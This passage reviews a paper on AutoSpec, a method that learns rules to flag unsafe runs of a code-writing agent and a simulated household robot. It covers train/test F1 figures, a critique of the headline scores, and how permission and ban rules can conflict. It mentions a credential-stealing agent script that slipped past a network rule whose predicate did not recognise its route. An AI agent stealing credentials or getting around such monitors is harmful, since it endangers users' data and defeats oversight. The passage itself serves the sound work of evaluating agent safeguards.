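In the paper's example, a rule that flags network calls also flags nine safe scripts that install software with a package manager. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds that the rule missed a script that stole credentials, because the script reached the network in a way the rule's predicate didn't recognise. AutoSpec adds a rule for code that reads credentials and contacts an outside server. It can only recombine predicates that somebody has already written, and each domain had 16 to 24 of them.

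Ma and colleagues used 191 runs of a code-writing agent and 100 runs of a simulated household robot. They learned the rules from 70% of the runs and applied them to the other 30% to test whether the rules transfer.

| | Code | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the runs used for learning | 0.973 | 0.889 |
| F1 on the other runs | 0.957 | 0.842 |
| Share of unsafe runs caught (other runs) | 91.7% | 88.9% |
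| Share of flagged runs that were unsafe (other runs) | 100% | 80.0% |

These figures are more reliable than the paper's headline F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93, which match its results on the training data. The error counts behind the robot's headline score also match the full set of 100 runs, not a separate test set.

The rules transferred well to similar runs, but the random split doesn't test them on a new model or new tools. The code results may also be too optimistic, because a language model generated the safe examples from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates. This probably made safe and unsafe code easier to separate.

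AutoSpec's rules can only flag a run as unsafe, so they can't give opposite decisions. Adding more of them can still cause more false blocks, and a learned ban can conflict with a permission already in the firm's policy. A policy with 30 permissions and 20 bans has 600 pairs of one permission and one ban to check, and each new ban adds 30 more. Deleting a rule can't create a conflict between the remaining rules, but it can leave some cases with no rule.

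A conflict can appear even when nobody has edited a rule. Suppose one of the firm's rules allows email unless the recipient is a stranger or unknown, and another denies it unless the recipient is staff or a client. With the four types of recipient used earlier, each email matches exactly one of these rules. If the firm then adds "contractor" as a fifth type, an email to a contractor matches both rules, and they give opposite decisions.
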